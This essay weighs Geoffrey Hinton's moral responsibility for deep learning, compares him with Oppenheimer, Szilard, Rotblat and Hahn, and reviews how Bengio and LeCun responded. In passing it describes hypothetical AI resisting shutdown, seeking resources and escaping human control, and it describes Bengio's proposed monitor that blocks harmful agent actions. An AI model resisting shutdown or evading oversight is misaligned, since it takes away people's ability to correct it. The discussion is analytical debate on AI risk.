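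Yet almost nobody paid attention to Werbos. The method became popular only after Hinton and his co-authors published in *Nature* in 1986, about 12 years after Werbos proposed it. To help get the paper accepted, Hinton spent a long time explaining it to the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who he guessed would be one of the referees. Sutherland was impressed by a small network that had learned facts about family trees and developed its own features, such as a person's nationality and generation. Independent discovery is good evidence that the technology would have come, but a poor guide to when, because a method can go unused for years until someone makes others care about it.

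By 2012 Hinton would have been easier to replace. A Swiss team had won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics chips, so somebody else would probably have had a success like AlexNet's fairly soon. But Hinton had trained several of the people most likely to replace him, including LeCun, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and without him their careers would have been different too.

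Hinton's own estimate of the delay, "a week or two", therefore looks too short. Nobody can say what the right figure is, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose deep learning arrives in 2012 with Hinton and in 2017 without him. He is then responsible for five years of benefits and harms that would otherwise have come later, such as medical discoveries and fraud. If machines more intelligent than people follow 18 years after deep learning, they arrive in 2030 instead of 2035, so he is also responsible for everybody having five fewer years to prepare.

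It is unclear whether those five years would have been useful. Governments could have used them to build institutions, and philosophers to think. But safety researchers learn much of what they know by studying working systems, and without deep learning they would have had little to study. Chips would also have been far better by 2017, so progress after a late start might have been faster. The dangerous machines might then have arrived in 2032, after only 15 years of experience with the technology instead of 18. On those figures, Hinton would have given people more time with the systems they need to understand.

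Even two weeks might matter. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that five more years of preparation would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, with each week contributing equally. Two weeks would then cut it by about 0.008 of a point, or roughly 600,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion. Glover warned against treating an effect as negligible just because the problem is enormous. The same arithmetic would apply to getting medicine two weeks earlier, so it shows only that "a week or two" is a weaker excuse than it sounds, not that Hinton did harm overall.

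The date also matters because Hinton says he regrets that AI is "coming faster than we expected", and the replaceability argument is weakest on timing. If he brought AI forward by only a week, he can regret its speed much as anyone else might, but if he brought it forward by years, he helped to cause what he regrets.

### The lorry driver

A person can cause something without being to blame for it. In a 1976 paper, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) adds that the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Everyone who sees the accident will be horrified, but only the driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who killed the child. People would try to comfort him by saying he could not have prevented it, but they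 would also think something was wrong with him if he agreed at once and drove on.

Agent-regret explains how Hinton can say both "I would do the same again" and "I regret it". The driver could truthfully say that, knowing only what he knew that morning, he would take the same road at the same speed, and still wish desperately that he had not taken it. He judges his decision by what he knew when he made it, but his regret is about the result, which can be terrible even when the decision was good.

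Being replaceable is little comfort to someone in this position. If a second lorry had been close behind and would certainly have hit the child had the first not done so, the first driver made no difference to whether the child died, but it is hard to believe that he would sleep any better for knowing it. If Hinton feels agent-regret, his estimate of a week or two is a response to a charge of guilt and does not lessen the regret.

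It is less clear that Hinton does feel agent-regret. The driver killed the child directly, whereas any future AI disaster would also depend on the actions of thousands of other people, most of whom Hinton never met. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* mentions the philosopher David Enoch's suggestion that people feel something similar over more distant connections, as when their own country does something appalling. Hinton's sadness at having put his life into AI could be a feeling of that kind. He also regrets that AI is arriving too quickly, but a worried bystander could feel the same regret.

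How other people judge Hinton will also depend on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses the term for cases in which people can rightly be judged for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. The usual example is two equally careless drivers, one of whom hits a child while the other gets home safely. They took the same risk, but most people blame the first far more. What Hinton did before 2023 will be the same however AI turns out. Biographers will probably treat his remorse as an endearing scruple if it turns out well, but if it turns out badly they will search everything he said in those years for the moment when he should have known.

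### What he could have foreseen

The comparison with the lorry driver assumes that Hinton was not careless. The best case against him is that people had been warning about the dangers of intelligent machines for decades. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines could be expected to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it when they really wanted something else. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and noted that people would need to keep it under control. Wiener and Good had both published their warnings before Hinton started his doctorate, though Turing's lecture was not published until later.

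Still, it would have been odd to act on these warnings in 1986. Hinton was then using a computer that did fewer than 100,000 calculations a second. Turing and Good had written about machines in general, and nothing suggested that this unpopular method would produce the kind they described. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls that most people in AI then assumed that humans would have to deliberately build the meanings of words into a machine. Wright doubts that even Hinton fully understood what his approach could lead to. A journalist's memory of one conversation is weak evidence, but it fits what Hinton says about himself, and nobody seems to have found anything from the 1980s that contradicts it.

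The excuse becomes weaker after 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. By 2018, Wright reports, Hinton was telling audiences that language systems worked much better when people put no linguistic knowledge into them, so he knew that these networks were acquiring abilities nobody had designed. Dent (2020) wrote in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that researchers have a duty to consider even the unlikely outcomes of their work. But Dent was thinking mainly of systems that help people make decisions, and a reader could have agreed with all of it without thinking of an AI takeover.

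The most damaging evidence comes from Hinton himself. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker asked him whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is almost exactly what he tells audiences now. He already had the main idea eight years before he left Google, but he felt no urgency because he did not expect such machines before 2070.

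Many experts shared Hinton's view that human-level AI was decades away, and some still held it when ChatGPT appeared. The early warnings came largely from people who did not build neural networks, and they offered little that an engineer could test on the systems of the day. But a forecast 55 years ahead is bound to be very uncertain, and Hinton had just seen his own field move much faster than most of his colleagues had thought possible. Wright argues that neural networks by their nature tend to produce abilities that nobody can predict precisely. This helps excuse Hinton for failing to predict what happened, but it is also a reason he should have allowed for being wrong about the date.

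Caution would have required little of Hinton in 2015. He could have continued his research while putting some of his time and reputation into asking how people might control its results. His failure to do so was a fault, though a fairly ordinary one that most of his colleagues shared. It is a much smaller fault than wrongly inventing AI, and it is close to what he admitted in Stockholm when he said he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

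The replaceability argument does not excuse Hinton's silence in 2015. Other people could have improved backpropagation, and eventually did, but he was the most famous researcher in deep learning, and very few people could have told the field with the same authority that it should start worrying about control. When Hinton did not, nobody of the same standing did so instead.

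## The comparison with Oppenheimer

Hinton's 2015 remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones came at the end of a conversation with Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. The rest of the conversation appears in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian, who was listening, noticed an awkward smile and was reminded of J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer had said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

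Hinton did not name Oppenheimer but was very probably thinking of him. Metz reported in 2023 that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase the same remark. Metz added, "He does not say that anymore." So Hinton had compared himself to Oppenheimer before he left Google to explain why he was continuing his work, though journalists have since used the comparison to explain why he changed his mind.

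The exchange with Bostrom also weakens Hinton's later defence that he had not been very aware of the risks. In 2015 he already expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and he said he kept going because the work was so enjoyable. He may have been exaggerating to Bostrom, and he was talking about misuse, not machines taking over, but he can hardly have been unaware that AI could be misused.

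### How journalists and film-makers took it up

Metz ended his article about Hinton's resignation with the Oppenheimer remark. NextDraft's newsletter item *Sweet Surrender*, which linked to the article, opened with the remark and joked that Hinton had "soured on the sweet tech he helped create".

Hinton's own nuclear comparison that week was about governments. BigDATAwire (2023) reported him saying that everyone would lose if AI took over, just as everyone would lose a nuclear war, so China and the United States should be able to agree on preventing it. A few days later, Fortune mentioned this comparison and his regret in a single sentence. Readers could easily make the mistake of thinking he was comparing himself to the makers of the bomb.

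Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened that July and made the comparison far more common. At a discussion before the release, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", according to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. In August he told the radio programme Fresh Air that "a lot of" AI researchers talked this way, according to Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'* (2023). He may have heard the comparison unusually often because he had directed the film, and how many researchers he meant is unclear. TechRadar made the line a quote of the day three years later.

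Nolan said these researchers were asking what responsibility scientists have for inventions with unintended consequences. That description fits AI better than it fits the bomb. The destruction of Hiroshima was intended, and the scientists at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that Oppenheimer directed, knew they were building a weapon for use in the war. The arms race that followed is a better example of an unintended consequence.

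In the transcript of an October 2023 segment of the television programme 60 Minutes, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), the narrator says that Hinton has no regrets because of AI's potential for good. Two sentences later the narrator says, "He reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer", and describes Oppenheimer as a man who invented the atomic bomb, campaigned against the hydrogen bomb and "found the world beyond his control". The remark could mean that Hinton mentioned Oppenheimer or that the programme's makers thought of him. Either way, the programme followed Hinton's denial of regret with a comparison to the scientist viewers were most likely to associate with regret. The segment ends with Hinton talking about how uncertain the future is.

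After the Nobel announcement, Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, placed Hinton in a line of troubled scientists that included Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein and Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. Confino wrote that Oppenheimer and Einstein struggled with the destruction "their atomic research caused". Einstein did not work on the bomb, but in 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously. Late in life he called this a great mistake, though he added that the fear of a German bomb gave him some justification. His was an outcome regret much like Hinton's, but it concerned a political act that he could easily have left undone, while Hinton's concerns decades of research.

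Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in 2026, tells Hinton's story through a different comparison. In Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About'*, Holt does not mention Oppenheimer. He structured the film like the story of a child growing up, with AI first learning to play Atari games and recognise animals, and later bypassing human commands. Hinton suggests in the film that people should think of AI as a new species rather than a technology. Holt filmed him in natural settings, partly because Hinton's father was an entomologist who discovered a stage of metamorphosis. A child or a new species, unlike a bomb, can come to want things its parents did not intend, which is the main fear about AI. But Holt's comparison is also biased, because it assumes that AI will develop a will of its own, which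 sceptics deny.

### Company heads in the same role

Writers have compared Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to Oppenheimer as well as Hinton. In September 2023, New York Magazine published a profile of Altman titled *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. Writing about Nolan's film in Alta Journal, Jennet Conant recalled that Altman had compared the scale of his project to the American effort to build the bomb. That comparison was about scale, not remorse. Writers who compare Altman to Oppenheimer usually have in mind the ambitious director of 1943, who still has his project to finish, while those who compare Hinton to him mean the troubled celebrity of the years after the war.

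Altman's job resembles Oppenheimer's more than Hinton's ever did, since he leads a large organisation trying to build a particular thing before its rivals. He may resemble General Leslie Groves even more. Groves was the army engineer who ran the whole Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and chose Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos. Anker (2025) credits Groves with the invention in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*.

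Neither Groves nor Oppenheimer had a financial stake in the bomb. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asked whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. The joke is crude but identifies a large difference, since Oppenheimer worked for a government at war, while the heads of AI companies sell what they make and grow rich if it succeeds. The comparison can flatter them, because it suggests historical importance and a heavy conscience and leaves out the money they stand to make.

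### What Oppenheimer did and said

Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist who had built up a leading department at Berkeley and done early work on what are now called black holes (Mecklin, 2023). His achievement at Los Alamos was getting a large group of brilliant and often quarrelsome people to produce a working weapon in little more than two years. Others had discovered nuclear fission and the chain reaction.

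Oppenheimer did not oppose using the bomb. In June 1945 he and three other physicists told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to dropping the bomb on a military target. Edward Teller, a colleague at Los Alamos, said Oppenheimer discouraged him from circulating a petition that urged restraint. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August killed as many as 200,000 people, according to Michigan Public.

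Oppenheimer voiced his doubts publicly in November 1945, when he told the American Philosophical Society that the scientists had made "an evil thing" by the standards of the world they had grown up in. He had already told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Nolan's film shows Truman calling him a crybaby afterwards. An essay from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, notes that Truman used the word in a later letter, though Oppenheimer may not have heard him say it.

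Oppenheimer's best-known statement of guilt is "the physicists have known sin", from a 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was speaking about physicists in general and did not say which sin. Years later he explained that he had meant the pride of thinking they knew what was good for mankind, not the deaths the bomb caused. In Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success, though he added that this did not mean he felt no distress.

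Oppenheimer never publicly apologised for Hiroshima. In Hinton's terms he had no guilty regret, or at least admitted to none. Although he is the twentieth century's most famous remorseful inventor, he was about as guarded as Hinton. The comparison is therefore better than many of the people who make it realise, because both men have declined to say that they should not have done the work, yet audiences have taken their words as a confession.

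Oppenheimer more clearly opposed the hydrogen bomb. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Oppenheimer signed a statement saying that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". The committee also objected that nobody had a design that was likely to work. Three months later, Truman ordered the programme to go ahead. The 60 Minutes narrator overstated Oppenheimer's opposition by saying that he "campaigned" against the bomb, since he did most of his arguing in secret reports.

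In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. He was explaining this change when he made the "technically sweet" remark in 1954, at a hearing to decide whether he could keep his access to government secrets. He told the panel that if his committee had known in 1949 what it knew by 1951, its report would have had a different tone. In the fuller version of the remark quoted by OODA Loop, he said that scientists go ahead with something technically sweet, and that it had been that way with the atomic bomb too.

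People usually quote the remark as Oppenheimer's explanation of the atomic bomb. In context, it is also an uncomfortable admission that he stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb once the physics became elegant, even though he had thought the weapon might be genocidal. It may not be a reliable account of his motives. He was under hostile questioning from people who suspected that his opposition was disloyal, so he had a strong reason to make that opposition sound technical and temporary. Hinton was under no such pressure when he gave Bostrom almost the same answer.

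The hearing ended Oppenheimer's career in government. In 1953 a former congressional aide had told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower had ordered a "blank wall" between him and secret information. Mecklin writes that the hearing lasted 19 days and that Oppenheimer's principled opposition to the hydrogen bomb was key to the decision against him. He had also opposed military plans for massive nuclear bombing of cities. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been biased and unfair.

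### How he became the face of the bomb

About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but the public mainly remembers Oppenheimer. A commentary in Physics Today traces this partly to the first reports. William Laurence of The New York Times, who had watched the test explosion in New Mexico, emphasised Oppenheimer, Teller and other physicists in his articles in late 1945. The Smyth Report, the government's first public account of the project, described the physics at length and played down the chemists, engineers and metallurgists, partly because much of the physics was already public and the government wanted to keep secret how to make the materials.

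The historian David Hecht followed the process over a longer period in *Storytelling and Science* (2015). He argued that people told Oppenheimer's story for their own purposes, such as praising or attacking science, settling old scores and promoting new policies. In different versions, Oppenheimer was a hero, a villain, a member of the establishment or a principled outsider. Nolan made a similar point when he told Mecklin that Oppenheimer was "the ultimate Rorschach test".

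This makes Oppenheimer a poor comparison. A journalist who calls Hinton an Oppenheimer may mean that he built something terrible, that he warned people and they ignored him, or that he is a famous scientist with worries. Readers will assume the version of Oppenheimer they know, which for most of them since 2023 is the one in Christopher Nolan's film. Nolan told Fresh Air that the heart of the film is the change from joy at the successful test to horror at what followed. Hinton's story has no such turning point, because the catastrophe he worries about has not happened.

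### How well the two cases match

Oppenheimer managed thousands of people working on a single device under army command, while Hinton had a small group of students. Hinton's best work belongs to an earlier stage, like the physics of the 1930s that made a bomb conceivable before anyone could build one. Ord (2022) sets out the scientific, engineering and political conditions that a country had to meet to get from that physics to a weapon, and gives many examples of countries that failed. Hinton was never in a position to refuse to build ChatGPT, as people sometimes say Oppenheimer could have refused to build the bomb. His former student Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist at OpenAI, had a job much more like Oppenheimer's.

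When Steven Bartlett asked Hinton in 2025 how AI differed from the atomic bomb, Hinton first said that the bomb "was really only good for one thing" and that anyone could see it was dangerous, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said AI will be useful in health care, education and almost every industry that has data. He argued that people will not stop developing AI, because it is too useful and because countries that sell weapons want it for battle robots.

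The difference does count in Hinton's favour, because he did not spend years trying to make something that would kill people, though critics can still accuse him of carelessness. By his account, he wanted to simulate a neural network to study the human brain. Joshua Rothman reported, in the profile that Scanlan annotated, that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that someone thought neural networks were promising, even though the one in the film sets out to destroy humanity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom the preserver of worlds* (2023) notes that nobody conceived of AI primarily as a weapon.

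But Hinton's answer to Bartlett compares a whole field with a single device. Nuclear physics has also been good for many things, including electricity and cancer treatment. Deep learning is more like nuclear fission, and an autonomous weapon that uses it would be more like the bomb. Hinton has recently used a comparison that avoids this problem. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reported his warning that AI will sooner or later cause its own Chernobyl. That kind of disaster can happen without anyone intending harm. The Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986 was there to generate electricity, and its operators lost control of it during a safety test.

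Oppenheimer also knew roughly what the bomb would do. The Los Alamos scientists underestimated some of the effects of radiation, and Nolan remarked that they understood fallout in theory but had to learn about it from experiment, but they knew the bomb would destroy a city. Hinton did not expect machines to rival people within his lifetime. The two men are closer on misuse, which Hinton said in a 2015 conversation that he expected, yet he carried on. The Oppenheimer comparison is therefore a stronger criticism of Hinton when it rests on that conversation than when it rests on the fear of a takeover that made him famous.

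Oppenheimer expressed his doubts publicly after the atomic bombs had killed a great many people. Hinton expressed his before the disaster he fears, so his warning can still be useful, but it is premature to call his doubts "remorse".

By the time Oppenheimer warned about nuclear weapons, photographs of Hiroshima had already convinced people that they worked, and the argument was about what governments would do. Hinton has to persuade people that the danger exists. His warning is more like a fear that physicists had before the first nuclear test. Nolan told Mecklin he had been fascinated to learn that the physicists saw a small chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He said they could not completely rule it out in theory and went ahead anyway.

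This case resembles the existential risk from AI because nobody could test the outcome safely. But the physicists had a well-established theory of how nuclear reactions gain and lose heat. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, used it to show that the fire would not spread, and was confident of the answer. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what machines more intelligent than people would do. Hinton told Bartlett that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The comparison with Oppenheimer can make Hinton's warning sound more certain than he says it is, because Oppenheimer's name reminds people of a danger they have seen on film.

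Neither Oppenheimer nor Hinton had much power over how others would use his work. According to the a16z essay, everyone in 1945 assumed that governments would decide what to do with nuclear weapons. Private companies decide most of what happens with AI, and governments are still working out how far to interfere. Oppenheimer had an official advisory position until the government took it away. Hinton has never had one, so he has less influence over policy, but no panel can silence him by withdrawing his clearance.

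Writers disagree about what AI researchers should learn from this part of the story. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a deep moral and political responsibility. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* is more pessimistic, emphasising that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warning about an arms race and "fired the starting gun". There is some evidence for both views. An account on Portside describes how Manhattan Project scientists gave lectures, wrote articles, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and helped win support for the law that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. The law passed in 1946, but the arms race happened anyway. The scientists' success with the law came from organising in large numbers, which the usual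 story of one tormented genius leaves out.

The remedies differ more than the dangers do. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped to write a plan for an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The plan failed, but it was sensible, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors can look for. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported that Hinton and 400 scientists had also called for a global body, to contain AI. But Hinton said in 2023 that it is very hard to verify whether people are developing the technology, as BigDATAwire reported. Inspectors could count chips and visit the biggest data centres, but anyone who obtains a trained network's weights can copy them onto a few disk drives, which is impossible with plutonium.

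Technical research might make AI safe, but it could not have done the same for Oppenheimer's bomb, which was built to kill. Hinton told Bartlett he hopes that enough clever people with enough resources will work out how to build AI that never wants to harm anyone. According to the Christian Science Monitor, David Nirenberg of the Institute for Advanced Study, which Oppenheimer once directed, argues that Oppenheimer did not expect better technology to make people safe. Oppenheimer was probably right about nuclear weapons, but if people apply his lesson to AI without adjusting it, they may neglect the technical research that Hinton thinks is most needed.

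Some inferences from the comparison hold up. Inventors usually lose control of what they invent, even when they have advised presidents. Rival countries can have good reason to cooperate to prevent a disaster that would destroy them both. Scientists also seem able to enjoy a problem so much that they put off asking what the solution is for. Hinton was borrowing Oppenheimer's words when he said this, however, so their two statements are not fully independent evidence. None of this affects how likely AI is to escape human control.

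### Szilard, Rotblat and Hahn

Other scientists of the nuclear age may suit Hinton better.

| Scientist | Part in the invention | When he saw the danger | What he did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Directed the laboratory that built the bomb | Before he started | Supported its use in 1945, then argued for international control |
| Leo Szilard | Thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 | Almost at once | Pressed for an American bomb in 1939, petitioned for restraint in 1945 |
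| Joseph Rotblat | Worked on the bomb as one of many physicists | Before he started | Left the project in late 1944, then campaigned for disarmament |
| Otto Hahn | Discovered fission in 1938 with Fritz Strassmann | Soon after the discovery | Took no part in the American bomb, spoke out against nuclear weapons in the 1950s |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Helped to make neural networks trainable | Misuse early, takeover as an urgent risk by 2023 | Left Google at 75 and warned the public |

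Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, told The New Yorker in 2015 how the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Szilard read the comment in the newspaper the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells AI researchers this story to show how quickly a breakthrough can come after an expert has ruled it out. It is a good warning against overconfidence, but experts have also often been right to dismiss ideas.

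Szilard is a useful model for Hinton because he did original science and then campaigned tirelessly in public. But unlike Hinton, he saw the danger from the beginning, and he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British navy to keep it secret. He then helped start the race by drafting the 1939 letter that Einstein signed. Posner explains in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the letter was written because America needed the bomb before Germany got it.

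Some AI companies now give a similar reason for hurrying. According to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Anthropic argues that it should press on in case China gets there first. Hinton told Kennedy he was glad that the company warned about safety but was not convinced by this argument. He asked whether it was better to join the most careful company and hope that it wins, or to try to slow everyone down. The heads of the companies resemble Szilard in 1939, when he chose to race, and Hinton resembles him in 1945, when he asked for restraint. By then Germany had surrendered, and it had never come close to making a bomb.

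The website Common Dreams describes Rotblat as the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one. Headlines made Hinton's departure from Google look similar, and many people took it that way, but he was not protesting against the company and had finished the work for which he was famous. Rotblat also agreed to keep his reasons to himself, whereas Hinton started giving interviews after he left.

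Scientific American has argued that making a film about Oppenheimer, rather than another scientist of his time, signals to today's scientists what society values. A film about Rotblat would send a different signal, because he gave up the most exciting physics of his generation when its justification disappeared, something Oppenheimer said scientists do not do.

Hahn may be the closest match, though he is less famous outside Germany than any of them. He was a chemist doing basic research, with no weapon in mind, when he and Strassmann found that uranium had produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the nucleus had split. Hahn was a prisoner of the British in August 1945 when an officer told him about Hiroshima, and he said he felt personally responsible for the deaths because his discovery had made the bomb possible. A few months later he learned that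 he had won the Nobel Prize. His distress was almost pure agent-regret, since he had neither built the bomb nor wanted anyone to use it. If Hinton's worst fears come true, he will be in much the same position, except that Hahn had no chance to warn the people of Hiroshima.

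## How other AI creators have responded to the same invention

Unlike the makers of the bomb, the people who built modern AI disagree about whether their invention is dangerous at all. Of the three who shared the Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio think it could lead to human extinction, and LeCun thinks they are wrong.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio sounded fairly calm when Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. He said he knew of no solid argument against risks as large as those Hinton feared, but he warned against excessive fear. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* called his view "more neutral". On 31 May a BBC headline reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Fortune reworded this the same day as "regrets over his life's work", and Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* carried the label "Inventor's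 Remorse". Neither Fortune's article nor Landymore's quotes Bengio using the word "regret".

That August, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never made the statement in the BBC headline. He said he had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful. He did not mention "You could say I feel lost," which Fortune and Landymore both quoted from the BBC interview. If the BBC quoted him correctly, he was presumably objecting to the words "over life's work" in the headline. The remark about feeling lost also sounds as if he was accepting a word the interviewer had offered him, much as Hinton says he did with Metz.

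In the essay, Bengio admitted fault more plainly than in anything in the headlines, about three months after journalists had reported his regret. He wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control. Hinton has said only that he wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

In 2019, Yoshua Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about how machines could escape human control. He understood the argument intellectually but didn't feel that it affected his own career, and he assumed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by the mistakes he had found. He had thought that neural networks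 lacked deliberate reasoning and had spent over two years working on a way to add it, so he could see how the remaining gap might close. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, reasoned noticeably better, probably without relying on any new principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio also tried to explain why other researchers were not alarmed. People like to think of themselves as good, he wrote, so they find comforting reasons not to believe that their work might be destructive. He included himself, saying he had been "looking the other way". A sceptic could make a similar psychological argument against him, since he also wrote that his 20-month-old grandchild was often in his thoughts, and love for a small child can make a distant danger feel close. Bengio allowed for this objection by asking people on both sides to examine the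 emotions behind their certainty.

One of his examples from nuclear history is more useful than the usual comparison with Oppenheimer. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution suits a scientist deciding what to claim, while Szilard's is better for deciding what to prepare for. Two AI researchers could therefore agree on the odds of a catastrophe and still sound opposed to each other.

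Bengio made his own bomb comparison that August. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then being told you had been building a bomb. Unlike Oppenheimer, the person Bengio described did not know what they were building, which makes them more like Otto Hahn.

Bengio testified to the United States Senate in 2023 and later chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that many governments support. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. It would only explain and predict, unlike the agents most companies are developing, which pursue goals and take actions. Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software could block the action if the probability was too high. Critics doubt that the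 method would be as reliable as he hopes. Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, noted that they also worry it would arrive too late to matter, because matching the leading systems is so expensive.

Bengio's public statements in 2026 were both hopeful and alarmed, which could be consistent if he had become more hopeful that a safe design exists but less hopeful that companies will wait for it. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He also said that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time", which by his own earlier account meant about three and a half years. The day after the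 September interview, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars.

The press has mostly stopped calling Yoshua Bengio lost. In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduced him as having "helped usher AI into the world". The story is still about a creator troubled by his invention, but the headline focuses on the danger rather than his feelings.

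### LeCun's refusal

LeCun has no regrets. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he recalled that car makers had used convolutional networks for automatic emergency braking. He said the systems had reduced frontal collisions by 40 per cent in Europe, and that saving lives "made me proud". Whatever the exact figure, this benefit has already occurred, unlike the catastrophe that worries Hinton and Bengio.

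LeCun's oldest argument against that catastrophe is that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In a 2019 Scientific American article quoted by Fortune, he and a co-author wrote that people confuse the two because they went together in the evolution of primates. They argued that intelligence is an adaptation like horns, which do not make an animal want to rule. In 2023, according to AI Business, he added that the people who dominate others are "definitely not the smartest".

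This is a good answer to the claim that clever machines will automatically want power. It is a weaker answer to the argument safety researchers usually make, which is called instrumental convergence. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. It may seek money, computing power or access to other systems for similar reasons, even if it has no desire to dominate. LeCun replies that engineers will choose the goals and build in limits. His real disagreement with Bengio is about whether engineers can do that reliably.

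LeCun also thinks that today's chatbots are the wrong kind of machine to fear. In *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he argued that language models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. His alternative is a system that learns a simplified model of the physical world and uses it to predict the result of each possible action. He has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build it. Yet he told James Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day match people in every field. He therefore accepts the premise many people find hardest to believe, but disagrees about how soon it will happen, which technology will bring it about and how hard the result will be to control.

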